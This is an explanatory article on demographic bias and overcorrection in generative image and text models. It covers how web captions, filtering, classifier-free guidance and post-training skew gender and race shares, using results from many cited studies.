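# Bias and overcorrection in generative AI outputs, and why plausible outputs can hide errors

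## Bias, correction and plausibility in generated text and images

Generative AI models produce text, images or other media in response to a written request, called a prompt. They learn from very large collections of human-made material, most of it from the web, and their outputs reflect the social patterns in that material. If a prompt asks for a hundred pictures of a doctor without mentioning sex or race, the pictures will still show some mix of both, and researchers have often found that mix lopsided. Developers have tried to correct this, but some of their corrections have introduced new errors or a bias in the opposite direction. The same models also produce false statements in confident, well-formed prose, and readers often accept them. Both stereotyped pictures and false statements can result from training that rewards a model for producing what is typical.

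### How the generators work

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model on the longer text, repeating these steps to produce a whole essay.

During training on existing text, a program checks the probability the model gave to the token a person wrote next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise it slightly. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is large when the probability was very low. Averaged over the data, the penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that "The doctor picked up" continues with "his bag" 60 times in a hundred and with "her bag" 40 times.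 The average penalty is then smallest at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and sampling directly from them would reproduce the 60–40 split.

Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture and teaches a network to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise, estimates the noise using the prompt, removes part of it, and repeats until a clean picture remains. Gupta and Brown (2026) used 30 of these steps for every picture in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, which compares four generations of the open image generator Stable Diffusion. They also fixed the seed and the guidance scale. The seed determines the starting noise, so a new seed gives a new picture under the same prompt. The guidance scale, 7.5 in their tests, determines how strongly the picture must match the prompt.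 A test for bias needs many pictures because each one depends so much on its seed.

A base model has had only this imitation training. A base language model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both patterns. Companies therefore add post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour, usually with example answers and human or automated ratings. Chat assistants receive a lot of post-training. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is much closer to a base model, though its developers gave it extra training on a selection of higher-quality images. A commercial product may also rewrite the user's prompt before the model receives it. An outside tester usually sees only the combined result, so they cannot easily tell whether a skew came from the web or from something the company did afterwards.

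### One generated doctor, three references

Bias here means a gap between the shares of different groups in a model's outputs and their shares in a reference distribution. The reference can be the training data, workforce statistics or equal shares. Whether a given share of women among generated doctors counts as biased therefore depends on the reference chosen.

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) sampled 500 images with the word "doctor" in their captions from LAION, the public collection of web images and captions used to train Stable Diffusion. An automated classifier labelled 40.8% of the people in the images as women. Women's share of active US physicians in 2025 was similar, and also below 50%, at 39.2%, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings*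 (2026).

Seshadri and colleagues then used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 500 images for each of four prompts that didn't mention gender. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| Prompt | Women in the pictures | Gap from training images | Gap from US physicians | Gap from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of the face of a doctor" | 38.2% | −2.6 | −1.0 | −11.8 |
| "A portrait photo of a doctor" | 8.8% | −32.0 | −30.4 | −41.2 |
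| "A photo of a doctor smiling" | 12.6% | −28.2 | −26.6 | −37.4 |
| "A photo of a doctor at work" | 53.4% | +12.6 | +14.2 | +3.4 |

Women's share of the face pictures is within three points of their share of both the training images and the workforce, but almost 12 points below parity. The pictures of doctors at work are close to parity but overstate women's share of the profession by 14 points. The portraits underrepresent women against all three references. All four results come from one model and one occupation, so a change in prompt wording alone can move an output from one side of a reference to the other.

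As Seshadri and colleagues point out, comparing a model's output with its training data shows whether the model added to the skew it learned from, while comparing it with the world shows how well data and model together reflect reality. Using equal shares as the reference reflects a view about what pictures ought to show. Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, say the choice depends on how a picture will be used. The workforce is the right standard if the picture is meant to portray the profession as it is, but equal representation may be if the picture will shape who feels they belong there. Of their thousand generated ophthalmologists, 69% were men, compared with 73% of actual US ophthalmologists, so the pictures slightly understated men's share of the workforce and came a little closer to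 equal representation.

A single percentage makes each of the references look more certain than it is. The training-data reference is available only where the data are public, which excludes most commercial products. Even with public data, researchers have to decide which captions to include. Among LAION images captioned "engineer", Seshadri and colleagues found 40% women where the caption stated a gender and 10% where it did not. A prompt that leaves gender out resembles only the second group.

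The share of doctors who are women depends on who counts as a doctor. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* gives 2025 averages of 25.9% for surgeons and 41.7% for "other physicians", a category that excludes surgeons, radiologists and emergency doctors. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 1.5 million fictional workers written by language models, used a figure of 46% for doctors, from the Bureau's 2023 data. In England, women are the majority of specialty doctors, at 53% in the National Health Service data that *Seeing Is Believing?* used. The share of women in Stable Diffusion's face pictures, one point below the share among American physicians, would be about 15 points below the English figure.

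Age matters too, since younger doctors are more often women. *Generative AI in Medicine* compared one set of generated pictures with practising physicians and found women significantly underrepresented in 6 of 19 specialties. When the same pictures were compared with current residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, the number rose to 12.

The choice of reference, workforce shares or equal shares, matters most in occupations with a skewed workforce. Registered nurses in the United States are 87.3% women. If 70% of generated nurses were women, that would be 20 points above an equal share and about 17 below the workforce share. Scientists are nearly balanced, at 48% women in the statistics that Gupta and Brown used, so the two references are almost the same. The four Stable Diffusion models in their study drew only 1% to 18% of scientists as women, well below both references.

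Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, propose that whoever generates the images should first declare a target and then measure the distance to it. Their measure is the sum of the squared differences between each group's observed and target shares. They apply it to skin tone, but it also works for gender. With 38.2% women, the face pictures have an error of (0.382 − 0.392)² + (0.618 − 0.608)² = 0.0002 against US physicians and (0.382 − 0.5)² + (0.618 − 0.5)² = 0.028 against equal shares. The second error is over a hundred times larger, though the pictures are the same. The method does not determine which target is right, and Nizam and Davis do not claim that it does.

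### What counts as overcorrection

Overcorrection is a correction for bias that creates a new error or a bias in the opposite direction. Like bias, it has to be judged against a named reference. Suppose a developer changed the portrait generator so that it drew 53% women instead of 8.8%. The result would be close to equal shares but 14 points above the American workforce figure. Overcorrection is clearer in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), where OpenAI's generator made 82% of doctors and surgeons women, well above both an equal share and the American and English workforce figures. The 2024 pictures from Google's Gemini that showed people of color as Nazi soldiers are even easier to judge, because they can be compared with the historical record.

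An overshoot is also weak evidence that anyone corrected the model. The 53.4% for doctors at work came from a model with no known intervention in favour of women, under a slightly different prompt. Van der Linden and colleagues found that three of four language models made most of their fictional doctors women, and they interpret such reversals as a sign that safety training overcorrects. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the outputs alone cannot confirm it. Testing one specialty also cannot establish which way a generator skews in others. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* reports that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew 78.3% of adult critical-care doctors as women, compared with a real share of 27.3%, while Midjourney 6.0 drew 9.3% as women. But when Gandhi and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 for ophthalmologists, 79% were men.

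### Shift and exaggeration

The gap for one occupation does not show whether the bias across occupations is a shift or an exaggeration. A shift over- or underrepresents a group by a similar amount in every occupation, for example by making women ten percentage points too common among surgeons, teachers and mechanics. Exaggeration makes an already skewed occupation look more skewed than it is. If a job that is 87% women comes out as 100% and one that is 13% women comes out as 0%, the average gap across the two is zero. A tester who looked only at that average would report no bias, even though the outputs showed no men in the first job and no women in the second.

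*Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested six image generators. All six drew every nurse as a woman, and five drew 92% to 100% of surgeons as men. The sixth, FLUX, drew mostly female surgeons.

Van der Linden and colleagues separate the patterns by plotting the share of women in each occupation against their share in the outputs and fitting a curve. The curve's height at the middle occupation measures the shift. Its steepness measures exaggeration, because a curve steeper than one-to-one pushes low shares lower and high shares higher. A model can show both. They use the workforce as the reference throughout, treating it as a description rather than an ideal.

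### Fluency, plausibility and accuracy

Fluency, plausibility and accuracy are easy to confuse. Fluent text is easy to read, and a fluent image is clean and easy to take in at a glance. An output is plausible if it resembles what people usually write or photograph, and accurate if it is true.

Physician statistics from the AAMC show that plausibility is a poor guide to accuracy. The仿statement that 39.2% of active US physicians were women in 2025 is fluent, plausible and accurate. With 36.8% in its place, the sentence would be just as fluent and plausible, but false. Accurate figures can also seem implausible. In 2025, 77.5% of the country's pulmonary disease specialists were 65 or older, which sounds like a misprint but is correct. The specialty turned into pulmonary critical care decades ago, so presumably few younger doctors are listed under the old name.

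Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, writes in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* that he and his colleagues use the term "epistemia" for when a reader takes linguistic plausibility as a substitute for truth. He also makes the much stronger claim that language models cannot represent truth at all. The distinction between plausibility and truth does not depend on that claim, and it also applies to a model that is usually right.

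Imitation training aims at plausibility. The penalty for a token depends on whether a person wrote it, not on whether the sentence was true. An image model likewise learns to reconstruct the pictures people posted, regardless of who is in them. This often produces accurate output, since much of what people write about familiar subjects is true. But when what is typical differs from what is true, this training favours what is typical, and developers have to use post-training to get whatever else they want.

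Gandhi and colleagues found stethoscopes on 17% of AI-generated ophthalmologists, against 2% of the ophthalmologists in pictures from search engines, and white coats on 68% against 53%. About 82% of the generated ophthalmologists looked younger than 50, although fewer than half of Canadian ophthalmologists are. Ophthalmologists have little use for a stethoscope, which is for listening to hearts and lungs. Adding one makes the person look more like a doctor, though less like an ophthalmologist, and a casual viewer would hardly notice the mismatch.

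Stereotyped images and false sentences both go unnoticed largely because each one looks plausible. A single picture of a male surgeon contains nothing false, since most surgeons are men, and the skew appears only when someone counts a few hundred pictures. A false sentence is wrong on its own, but readers who do not already know the answer have no reason to question it if its form and content resemble those of true sentences on the subject.

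## How web data teaches a model skewed associations

An image generator learns what a mechanic looks like from the pictures and captions people post online. Some groups appear in those pictures more often than others, and people mention a person's group in a caption mostly when they find it unusual. Together, these patterns can teach a model a stronger association than a count of the pictures would suggest.

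### Who is in the data

For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled almost all of an early version of LAION, which had 400 million image-caption pairs. Of the roughly 200 million people large enough in the frame to judge, the classifier labelled 42% as men and 35% as women, and could not assign the rest to either. Race was harder to label. The classifier had too little information to judge more than half of the people, and two human checkers often disagreed with each other. Still, the group labelled White was about four times as large as the next largest group, labelled Black.

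In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) measured the larger successor, using the cleaned version that LAION released in 2024. They sampled about a million web addresses, of which fewer than half still yielded the original image, and found 79,902 usable faces. The male share was 57% to 61% according to one classifier and above 70% according to another. Sampling error was only about half a percentage point, so the disagreement comes from the classifiers, and the existence of a male majority is much more certain than its exact size. Both classifiers labelled 50% to 60% of the faces White. In both sets of labels, women were overrepresented among the young and men among the old, which leaves a model with relatively few older women to learn from. The multilingual half of the collection was somewhat more racially diverse than the English half but had an even larger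 male majority.

Text has a similar imbalance. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) cite a count in which fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. They searched Dolma, an open and overwhelmingly English corpus of about three trillion tokens, for sentences containing both an occupation and a gendered word such as "she" or "him". Only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 85%.

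Captions also link groups of people with particular subjects. When Girrbach and colleagues selected LAION captions containing any of 63 crime-related words, men appeared in the pictures 57% more often than their overall share would predict. People the classifier labelled Middle Eastern appeared 206% more often than expected, or about three times as often, and Black people appeared 51% more often. White people appeared 22% less often. A model cannot determine from such captions whether the person pictured committed the crime, reported it or played a detective on television.

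### Marked and unmarked words

People leave out what they expect others to take for granted. This creates a gap between descriptions and reality that researchers call reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone posting a photo from a stadium writes "at the game today!" and doesn't say how many people are in the photo. Writers also mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, because readers assume bananas are yellow.

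Linguists call a word or phrase marked if it carries an explicit sign of a category and unmarked if it doesn't. "Female surgeon" is marked for gender and "surgeon" is unmarked. *Marked Personas* (2023) explains that the dominant group tends to go unmarked: masculinity is usually the default for gender, and American texts typically mention race only for people who are not White.

LAION's captions for mechanics follow this pattern. Among the training images that Seshadri and colleagues examined, 68% of female mechanics had captions stating their gender, compared with 30% of male mechanics. Suppose a collection has 1,000 captioned pictures of mechanics, 200 of them showing women, and the captions state gender at those rates.

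| Captions | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Gender stated | 136 | 240 | 36% |
| Gender not stated | 64 | 560 | 10% |

Women are 20% of the mechanics in the data but only 10% of those captioned simply "mechanic", because most of the women have captions that say "female". The prompt "a photo of a mechanic" doesn't mention gender either, so a model that had learned the data perfectly would draw women 10% of the time. This would happen even if nobody had labelled the "mechanic" pictures as male.

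The size of the effect depends on the difference between the two rates. If captions stated gender for half of the women and half of the men, both groups would shrink equally and women would remain at 20%. Uneven marking can also exaggerate the share of women in a mostly female job. Suppose 900 of 1,000 nurses are women, and captions state gender for 30% of the women and 68% of the men. The unmarked group then contains 630 women and 32 men, so it is 95% female. Across their 62 occupations, Seshadri and colleagues found that captions named women as women less often in jobs where women were more common, with a correlation of −0.46.

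Race is different because captions rarely mention it. COCO is a research collection of everyday photographs with captions by paid annotators. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) estimates that these annotators used a racial description for 0.54% of the people who appeared Black and 0.03% of those who appeared White. That is an eighteenfold difference, but both rates are so low that it barely affects who is described without a race. If captions on the wider web are similar, White people dominate the word "person" mainly because there are more pictures of them. The uneven labeling does affect the explicit phrases, because training data includes "a Black person" often enough for a model to connect the phrase with a face but hardly ever includes "a white person."

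Such an asymmetry appears in CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use its text encoder. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) compared CLIP's scores for "a photo of a person" with its scores for labels that named a race or ethnicity. The plain label scored highest for 47.9% of White faces, but for 5.0% or less of the faces in each of five other groups. In the equivalent test for gender, the plain label scored highest for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) later confirmed that White was CLIP's default racial category.

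Collecting more captions does little to reduce reporting bias, because the people who write them tend to leave out the same details. Kamath and colleagues studied omitted counts, positions, negations and time relations, but their result should also apply to omitted demographics. They estimate that only 0.1% of LAION captions describe where one thing is relative to another, and they found similar gaps in machine-written captions. Changing the instructions worked better. Annotators whose instructions asked for more detail mentioned counts and positions two to three times as often as others describing the same photographs.

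### The bias amplification paradox

A model that learns to fit its data should reproduce the skew in the data, yet several early studies found image generators producing a larger one. Seshadri and colleagues investigated this apparent paradox in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. For each of 62 occupations they took 500 random LAION images whose captions named the job, and compared them with pictures generated from the same four prompts they used for doctors. Their amplification score is

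A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. The score is positive when the generated pictures are further from an even split. For engineers, the training images were 25% women and the generated images 10%, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points for version 1.4.

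The mechanic example shows the flaw in this comparison. Almost 60% of the training captions stated a gender, but none of the prompts did. Among engineers whose captions didn't state a gender, women were also 10%, so the amplification disappears for engineers.

Captions and prompts differed in other ways too. A caption with the word "president" might refer to the head of a basketball team or a local business association, while the prompt "a photo of the face of a president" produced images of heads of state. Captions also described clothes, places and activities, which can suggest gender. Seshadri and colleagues therefore tried dropping captions with gender words and, separately, keeping only the 500 captions closest in wording to each prompt, as measured by a language model. They then combined the two methods. The table gives the amplification that remained in version 1.4, in percentage points.

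| Training captions used | All four prompts | "Face" prompt | "Portrait" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random captions naming the job | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Random, without gender words | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Closest in wording | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Closest, without gender words | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

About a third of the original gap remained after the full matching. That third was statistically indistinguishable from zero for the "face" and "smiling" prompts, but not for "portrait" and "at work".

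A final test removed the mismatch altogether by using the training captions as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points. Part of that result is trivial, because some captions specify gender, as in "female mechanic", and the pictures matched the stated gender 98% of the time. Captions without gender words are the better test, and amplification for those was 2.05 points.

Most of the 12.57 points therefore came from comparing unlike texts, and a tester who reports the naive figure as bias the model added is mistaken. But half of the gap for portraits remained unexplained, so the model may still have added some of the skew. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of CLIP, whose training data are not public. The averages leave out every occupation that leaned one way in training and the other way in generation, so they don't show how common such reversals are. A user who asks for an engineer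 still gets women 10% of the time, whether the model added to the skew or copied it from unmarked captions.

Girrbach and colleagues later tested the link between data and output on a much larger set of words, including social roles and descriptions as well as jobs. For each word, they compared the share of women in LAION-400M pictures with the share in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A straight line through the points accounted for 63% to 64% of the variation between words. This is strong evidence that words used beside pictures of women in the data lead the models to produce pictures of women. The models could still amplify the skew, because a steep line can fit as well as a shallow one, so the fit is much better evidence of which words lean female than of how far they lean.

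### When word counts fail

The connection is weaker for language models. Thaler and colleagues compared the Dolma corpus with the output of OLMo 7B, an open base model trained on it. On average, occupations were 25 percentage points from an even gender split in the corpus and 35 points in the model's text. The researchers did not match corpus sentences to their prompts, which began with phrases like "On a typical day, the [occupation]", so some of the ten-point difference may again come from comparing unlike texts. Still, the corpus and the model's text were skewed in the same direction.

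The newer OLMo 3 does not fit this account. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the model's 7-billion-parameter version write stories about workers whose gender the prompt did not specify. In nearly all of 84 occupations, even the base model made the workers women more often than US employment statistics would suggest. The first stage of post-training, on about 2.1 million example conversations, multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.31. That would raise the share of women in an occupation from 50% to about 70%.

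The example conversations are public, so Gadhia and colleagues could search them for the cause of the jump. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, too small a difference to explain it. Mentions of the 15 occupations they studied most closely leaned male, which should have pushed the model the other way. The model therefore did not simply copy how often the examples paired each gender with each job. Later preference training raised the odds further. The team did not count words in the far larger pretraining corpus, so the base model's lean towards women is also unexplained.

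### What filters remove

Developers usually filter web data before training, and a filter for one kind of content can also change the proportions of other content. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how this happened with filters for violent and sexual images. To check the filters, OpenAI trained one copy of an earlier generator, GLIDE, on the unfiltered data and another on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the first copy drew more men than women, while the second drew almost exclusively men.

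OpenAI suggested two reasons. Web images may show women in sexualized contexts more often than men, even if women and men appear equally often overall, and the classifiers that flagged images may have been biased. OpenAI had also set the filters to catch nearly everything objectionable, accepting many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

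As a rough measure of the effect, filtering made the word "woman" 14% rarer in captions and "man" 6% rarer. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. That seems a small change to turn a mostly male set of CEOs into an almost entirely male one. The filters may have removed some kinds of picture at a much higher rate than average, or training and sampling may have amplified a small shift. OpenAI published no count for CEOs that would show which happened.

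The remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. OpenAI illustrates the idea with a collection of images that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining images are cats. Counting the training penalty for each remaining dog image twice restores the balance.

For real images, there is no list of the categories a filter has disturbed, so OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the unfiltered collection. The image's weight is that probability divided by the probability that it came from the filtered collection. An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the cat and dog case, dogs are 1/2 of the unfiltered collection and 1/3 of the filtered one, so they get a weight of 1.5. Cats get 0.75, so a dog again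 counts twice as much as a cat.

The classifier had to be fairly weak for the reweighting to work. A perfect one would learn the filter's own rule, and because every remaining image satisfies that rule, all of them would get the same weight. A weaker classifier picks up only broad categories, such as dogs, that have become rarer. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within 1% of their unfiltered levels.

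Reweighting restored the balance of the unfiltered data, in which most CEOs were already men. OpenAI said that fixing this original skew was outside the project's scope. It also loosened the filters for the next model, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this reduced the bias against generating women.

### The same request in nine languages

Many languages mark gender in their grammar. German has "Doktor" for a male doctor and "Doktorin" for a female one, and speakers also use the masculine form when they don't know or don't care about the doctor's gender. This generic masculine is neutral by convention, but in experiments that *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites, it biased listeners towards men even when they were told to take it generically.

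*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) tested how image generators handle such words. The researchers wrote 3,630 prompts in nine languages, covering 150 occupations and 20 adjectives, and generated more than 1.8 million images with five multilingual models. In one pair made with the same model and seed, "doctor" and "Doktor" gave nearly identical pictures, except that the person's apparent gender changed.

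The bias score was the distance between the share of images showing women and one half, averaged over prompts. It runs from 0 for an even split to 0.5 for a single gender, and choosing each image's gender at random would give about 0.04 with 100 images per prompt. Every model scored well above that on job titles in the languages it supported. Explicitly feminine titles produced almost only women, so the models could draw a female firefighter when the prompt specified one.

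Within a language, replacing the job title with a description, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession", lowered the score on average but left a substantial skew. The pictures also matched the job title slightly less well, and the models needed more attempts to produce a visible face. For German, the researchers also tried the gender star, a spelling such as "Jurist\*in" that is meant to include everyone. It could change the pictured lawyer from a man to a woman, but usually not from a woman to a man. The models split the word into a masculine stem, a star and the feminine ending, and the ending seems to have had most of the influence.

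Differences between languages are harder to explain, because the study found no clear link between grammatical gender and bias. If grammatical marking were the main cause, German, French, Spanish, Italian and Arabic should have had the worst scores, since their job titles separate women from men more thoroughly than English captions do. English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese job titles are neutral and still gave skewed pictures, while one model became much more biased when the prompt changed from French to Spanish, which mark job titles in the same way. In the Technical University of Munich's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (2025), co-author Alexander Fraser says that language structures have "a considerable influence" on bias. That is true of the choice of wording within a language, but grammatical gender does not predict which language will be worse. Part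 of the reason may be that some multilingual generators adapt a text component first trained on English, which carries English associations into every other language.

Low bias scores sometimes reflected a model's failure to connect a job title with any kind of person. Models looked least biased in languages they did not officially support, where their scores were close to chance. Their images in those languages often had little to do with the prompt, and some prompts needed thousands of attempts to yield 100 faces.

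## How sampling and preference training enlarge a majority

Sampling and preference training can both enlarge a skew that a model learned from its data. During sampling, an image generator's guidance scale strengthens the influence of the prompt, including whatever the model associates with it. Preference training pushes a language model towards the answers most raters chose. Both can raise the ratio between two kinds of output to a power. If men outnumber women four to one, squaring the ratio gives sixteen to one, and the tenth power gives more than a million to one.

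### The arithmetic of guidance

At each denoising step, most image generators estimate the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one, called the null prompt. The difference between the two estimates indicates which changes would make the picture fit the prompt better. Classifier-free guidance, the standard method, exaggerates that difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

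Here w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the two unprompted estimates cancel, and the generator uses only the prompted one. Higher values give cleaner but less varied pictures. Some papers number the scale from 0 instead of 1, so their 6.5 is 7.5 here.

In an idealised account, a guided generator draws each picture x with a probability proportional to

p(x)·p(y|x)^w

where y is the prompt. The first factor is the probability of the picture when there is no prompt, and the second is the probability of the prompt given the picture.

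Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of men and women without a prompt, and 80% men for "engineer" at guidance scale w = 1. Suppose also that how well a picture fits the prompt depends only on whether it shows a man or a woman. Since the unprompted shares are equal, the 80:20 split comes entirely from p(y|x), which must be four times as large for men. At guidance scale w, the odds of drawing a man are then 4^w to 1.

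| Guidance scale | Odds of a man | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 7.5 | 32,768 to 1 | 99.997% |

The trained model is the same in every row. The last row uses Stable Diffusion 1.5's default guidance scale, but real pictures from that model are much less uniform than the row suggests. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 33 occupations at scales from 2.5 to 12.5. Even at each occupation's most skewed scale, the majority gender made up an average of 82.5% of the pictures.

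### Why real generators depart from the formula

The formula describes finished pictures, but a sampler applies guidance to noisy ones. Suppose w = 2 and p(y|x) is 0.8 for a finished picture of a man and 0.2 for one of a woman. Halfway through sampling, a noisy picture may be equally likely to become either. To match the formula, the sampler would have to square the two values and then average them, giving (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. Instead, it squares the noisy picture's own value, which is the average, 0.5, and gets 0.25. For a picture that is already clearly a man, both calculations give 0.64. The sampler therefore gives the ambiguous picture too little weight, and similar errors arise at every noise level.

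*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) describes this mismatch in general form. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) showed that neither of two common samplers produces the ideal distribution, and *What does guidance do?* (2024) rigorously analyzes how guided samples move. The formula still shows which way guidance pushes, but it can't predict a percentage.

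Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, tested a real generator, FLUX-Klein-9B. They used prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right, at a guidance scale of w = 1. Then they raised the scale, reusing the same 512 patterns of starting noise. One version became more common, and they could predict which by removing the coarse structure from the starting noise and seeing which version the generator drew. Some pictures still showed the other version even at high scales, as their theory predicts.

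The idealised formula predicts neither result. With equal unprompted shares, it would leave an even split unchanged at any scale and push any majority towards 100%. The experiment did not involve gender or race, but it suggests that guidance can create a majority as well as enlarge one.

### Model bias and guidance bias

Kim and colleagues separate the skew that guidance adds from the skew that was there before:

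total bias at scale w = (share at w − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share)

They call the first bracket guidance bias and the second model bias. In the engineer example, with w = 1 as the reference scale and 50% men as the target, model bias is 30 percentage points. At w = 3, guidance bias adds another 18.5. A different reference scale would move some of the total from one bracket to the other.

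On FLUX.2, a recent open image generator, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between guidance scales of 1 and 5 (the default is 4). Kim and colleagues compared low and high scales for 25 occupations, each with four prompt wordings, and used US workforce statistics to identify each occupation's majority gender. Raising the scale enlarged that majority in 96.2% of the male-majority cases but only 39.6% of the female-majority ones. Where the majority grew, the average increase was 18.2 points for men and 13.1 for women.

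Stable Diffusion 3 showed a much weaker asymmetry, at 75.0% against 70.8%, a gap of roughly two cases with about fifty on each side. The increases differed more clearly in size, at 8.4 points for men and 5.2 for women.

Kim and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the unprompted estimate. If a generator leans towards women when there is no prompt, then subtracting that estimate pushes the result towards men. The idealised formula shows how this works when the unprompted shares are unequal:

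odds at scale w = unprompted odds × (odds at w = 1 ÷ unprompted odds)^w

Raising the guidance scale w moves an occupation's share of women further from the unprompted share, unless the two are equal, in which case it stays the same. Suppose the unprompted share is 63% and an occupation's share is 55% at w = 1. At w = 4 the formula gives 31%, so guidance has turned a small female majority into a clear male one.

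In the real pictures, the balance point, where guidance changed nothing, was 63% women on FLUX.2 and 61% on Stable Diffusion 3. This is indirect evidence that the unprompted models lean female, which is a little surprising given the male majority in LAION. Kim and colleagues supported the explanation with a second test, in which they shifted the null prompt towards "male" and the balance points moved to 50% and 52%. The difference between male and female amplification fell from 3.8 points to 0.3 on Stable Diffusion 3. On FLUX.2 it fell from 8.2 to 4.7, so something else must contribute there.

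### Correcting the null prompt

The proposed fix, StayFair, makes this shift separately for each prompt. A text encoder turns the null prompt into a list of numbers, and StayFair moves those numbers along the line between the encodings of "male" and "female". It searches for the distance at which the lowest and highest guidance scales give about the same share of women. On FLUX.2, StayFair reduced the average variation across scales from 15.9 points to 8.4 and barely changed how well pictures matched their prompts.

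StayFair also helped with models that other researchers had already debiased. Researchers usually fit such corrections at one guidance scale, and the effect changes when a user picks another. In two debiased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of women varied by 13.2 and 19.3 points across scales, and StayFair reduced these variations to 7.6 and 9.4 points.

An older form of guidance uses a separate classifier to supply p(y|x), which allows a more direct test. On a collection of celebrity faces, the share of women changed by 20.6 points across guidance scales for "smiling" and by 39.2 points for "blond hair", which has a stronger gender imbalance in the data. When Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier so that its scores had similar distributions for men and women, these changes fell to 3.5 and 12.4 points.

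StayFair is meant to hold a group's share steady across scales, so most of the model bias remains. On FLUX.2, the majority gender still averaged 86% of the pictures at the most skewed scale, down from 94%. The search also has to generate pictures for every new prompt. A version that needs less computation estimates the shift from ten pictures, but on unseen prompts it reduced the variation only from 9.9 points to 8.6, while the full search reduced it to 7.8. Most of the tests treat gender as binary. In a smaller test with four racial groups, the variation fell from 20.2 points to 16.0.

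Checking many guidance scales takes a lot of computation because every combination of prompt, scale and seed needs a complete run of the generator. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a small model on a limited number of runs and using it to predict the results of the rest.

### Steps and added noise

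Guidance is one of several settings that matter. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) kept trained models fixed and varied three groups of sampler settings: guidance strength, the amount of computation (the number of denoising steps and the numerical method used for each), and randomness. Some samplers add fresh noise during generation, while others follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the picture.

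One study tested Stable Diffusion and small models trained on deliberately biased collections of digits and faces. The researchers counted how often pictures showed the usual pairing, such as a male surgeon, and how often they showed the rarer one. Changing the sampling settings alone could make the bias larger or smaller, so two testers can measure different biases in the same model if one of them uses faster settings. The researchers hypothesize that fresh noise and small numerical errors push the sampler off its fixed path and towards rarer pictures.

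### Temperature in language models

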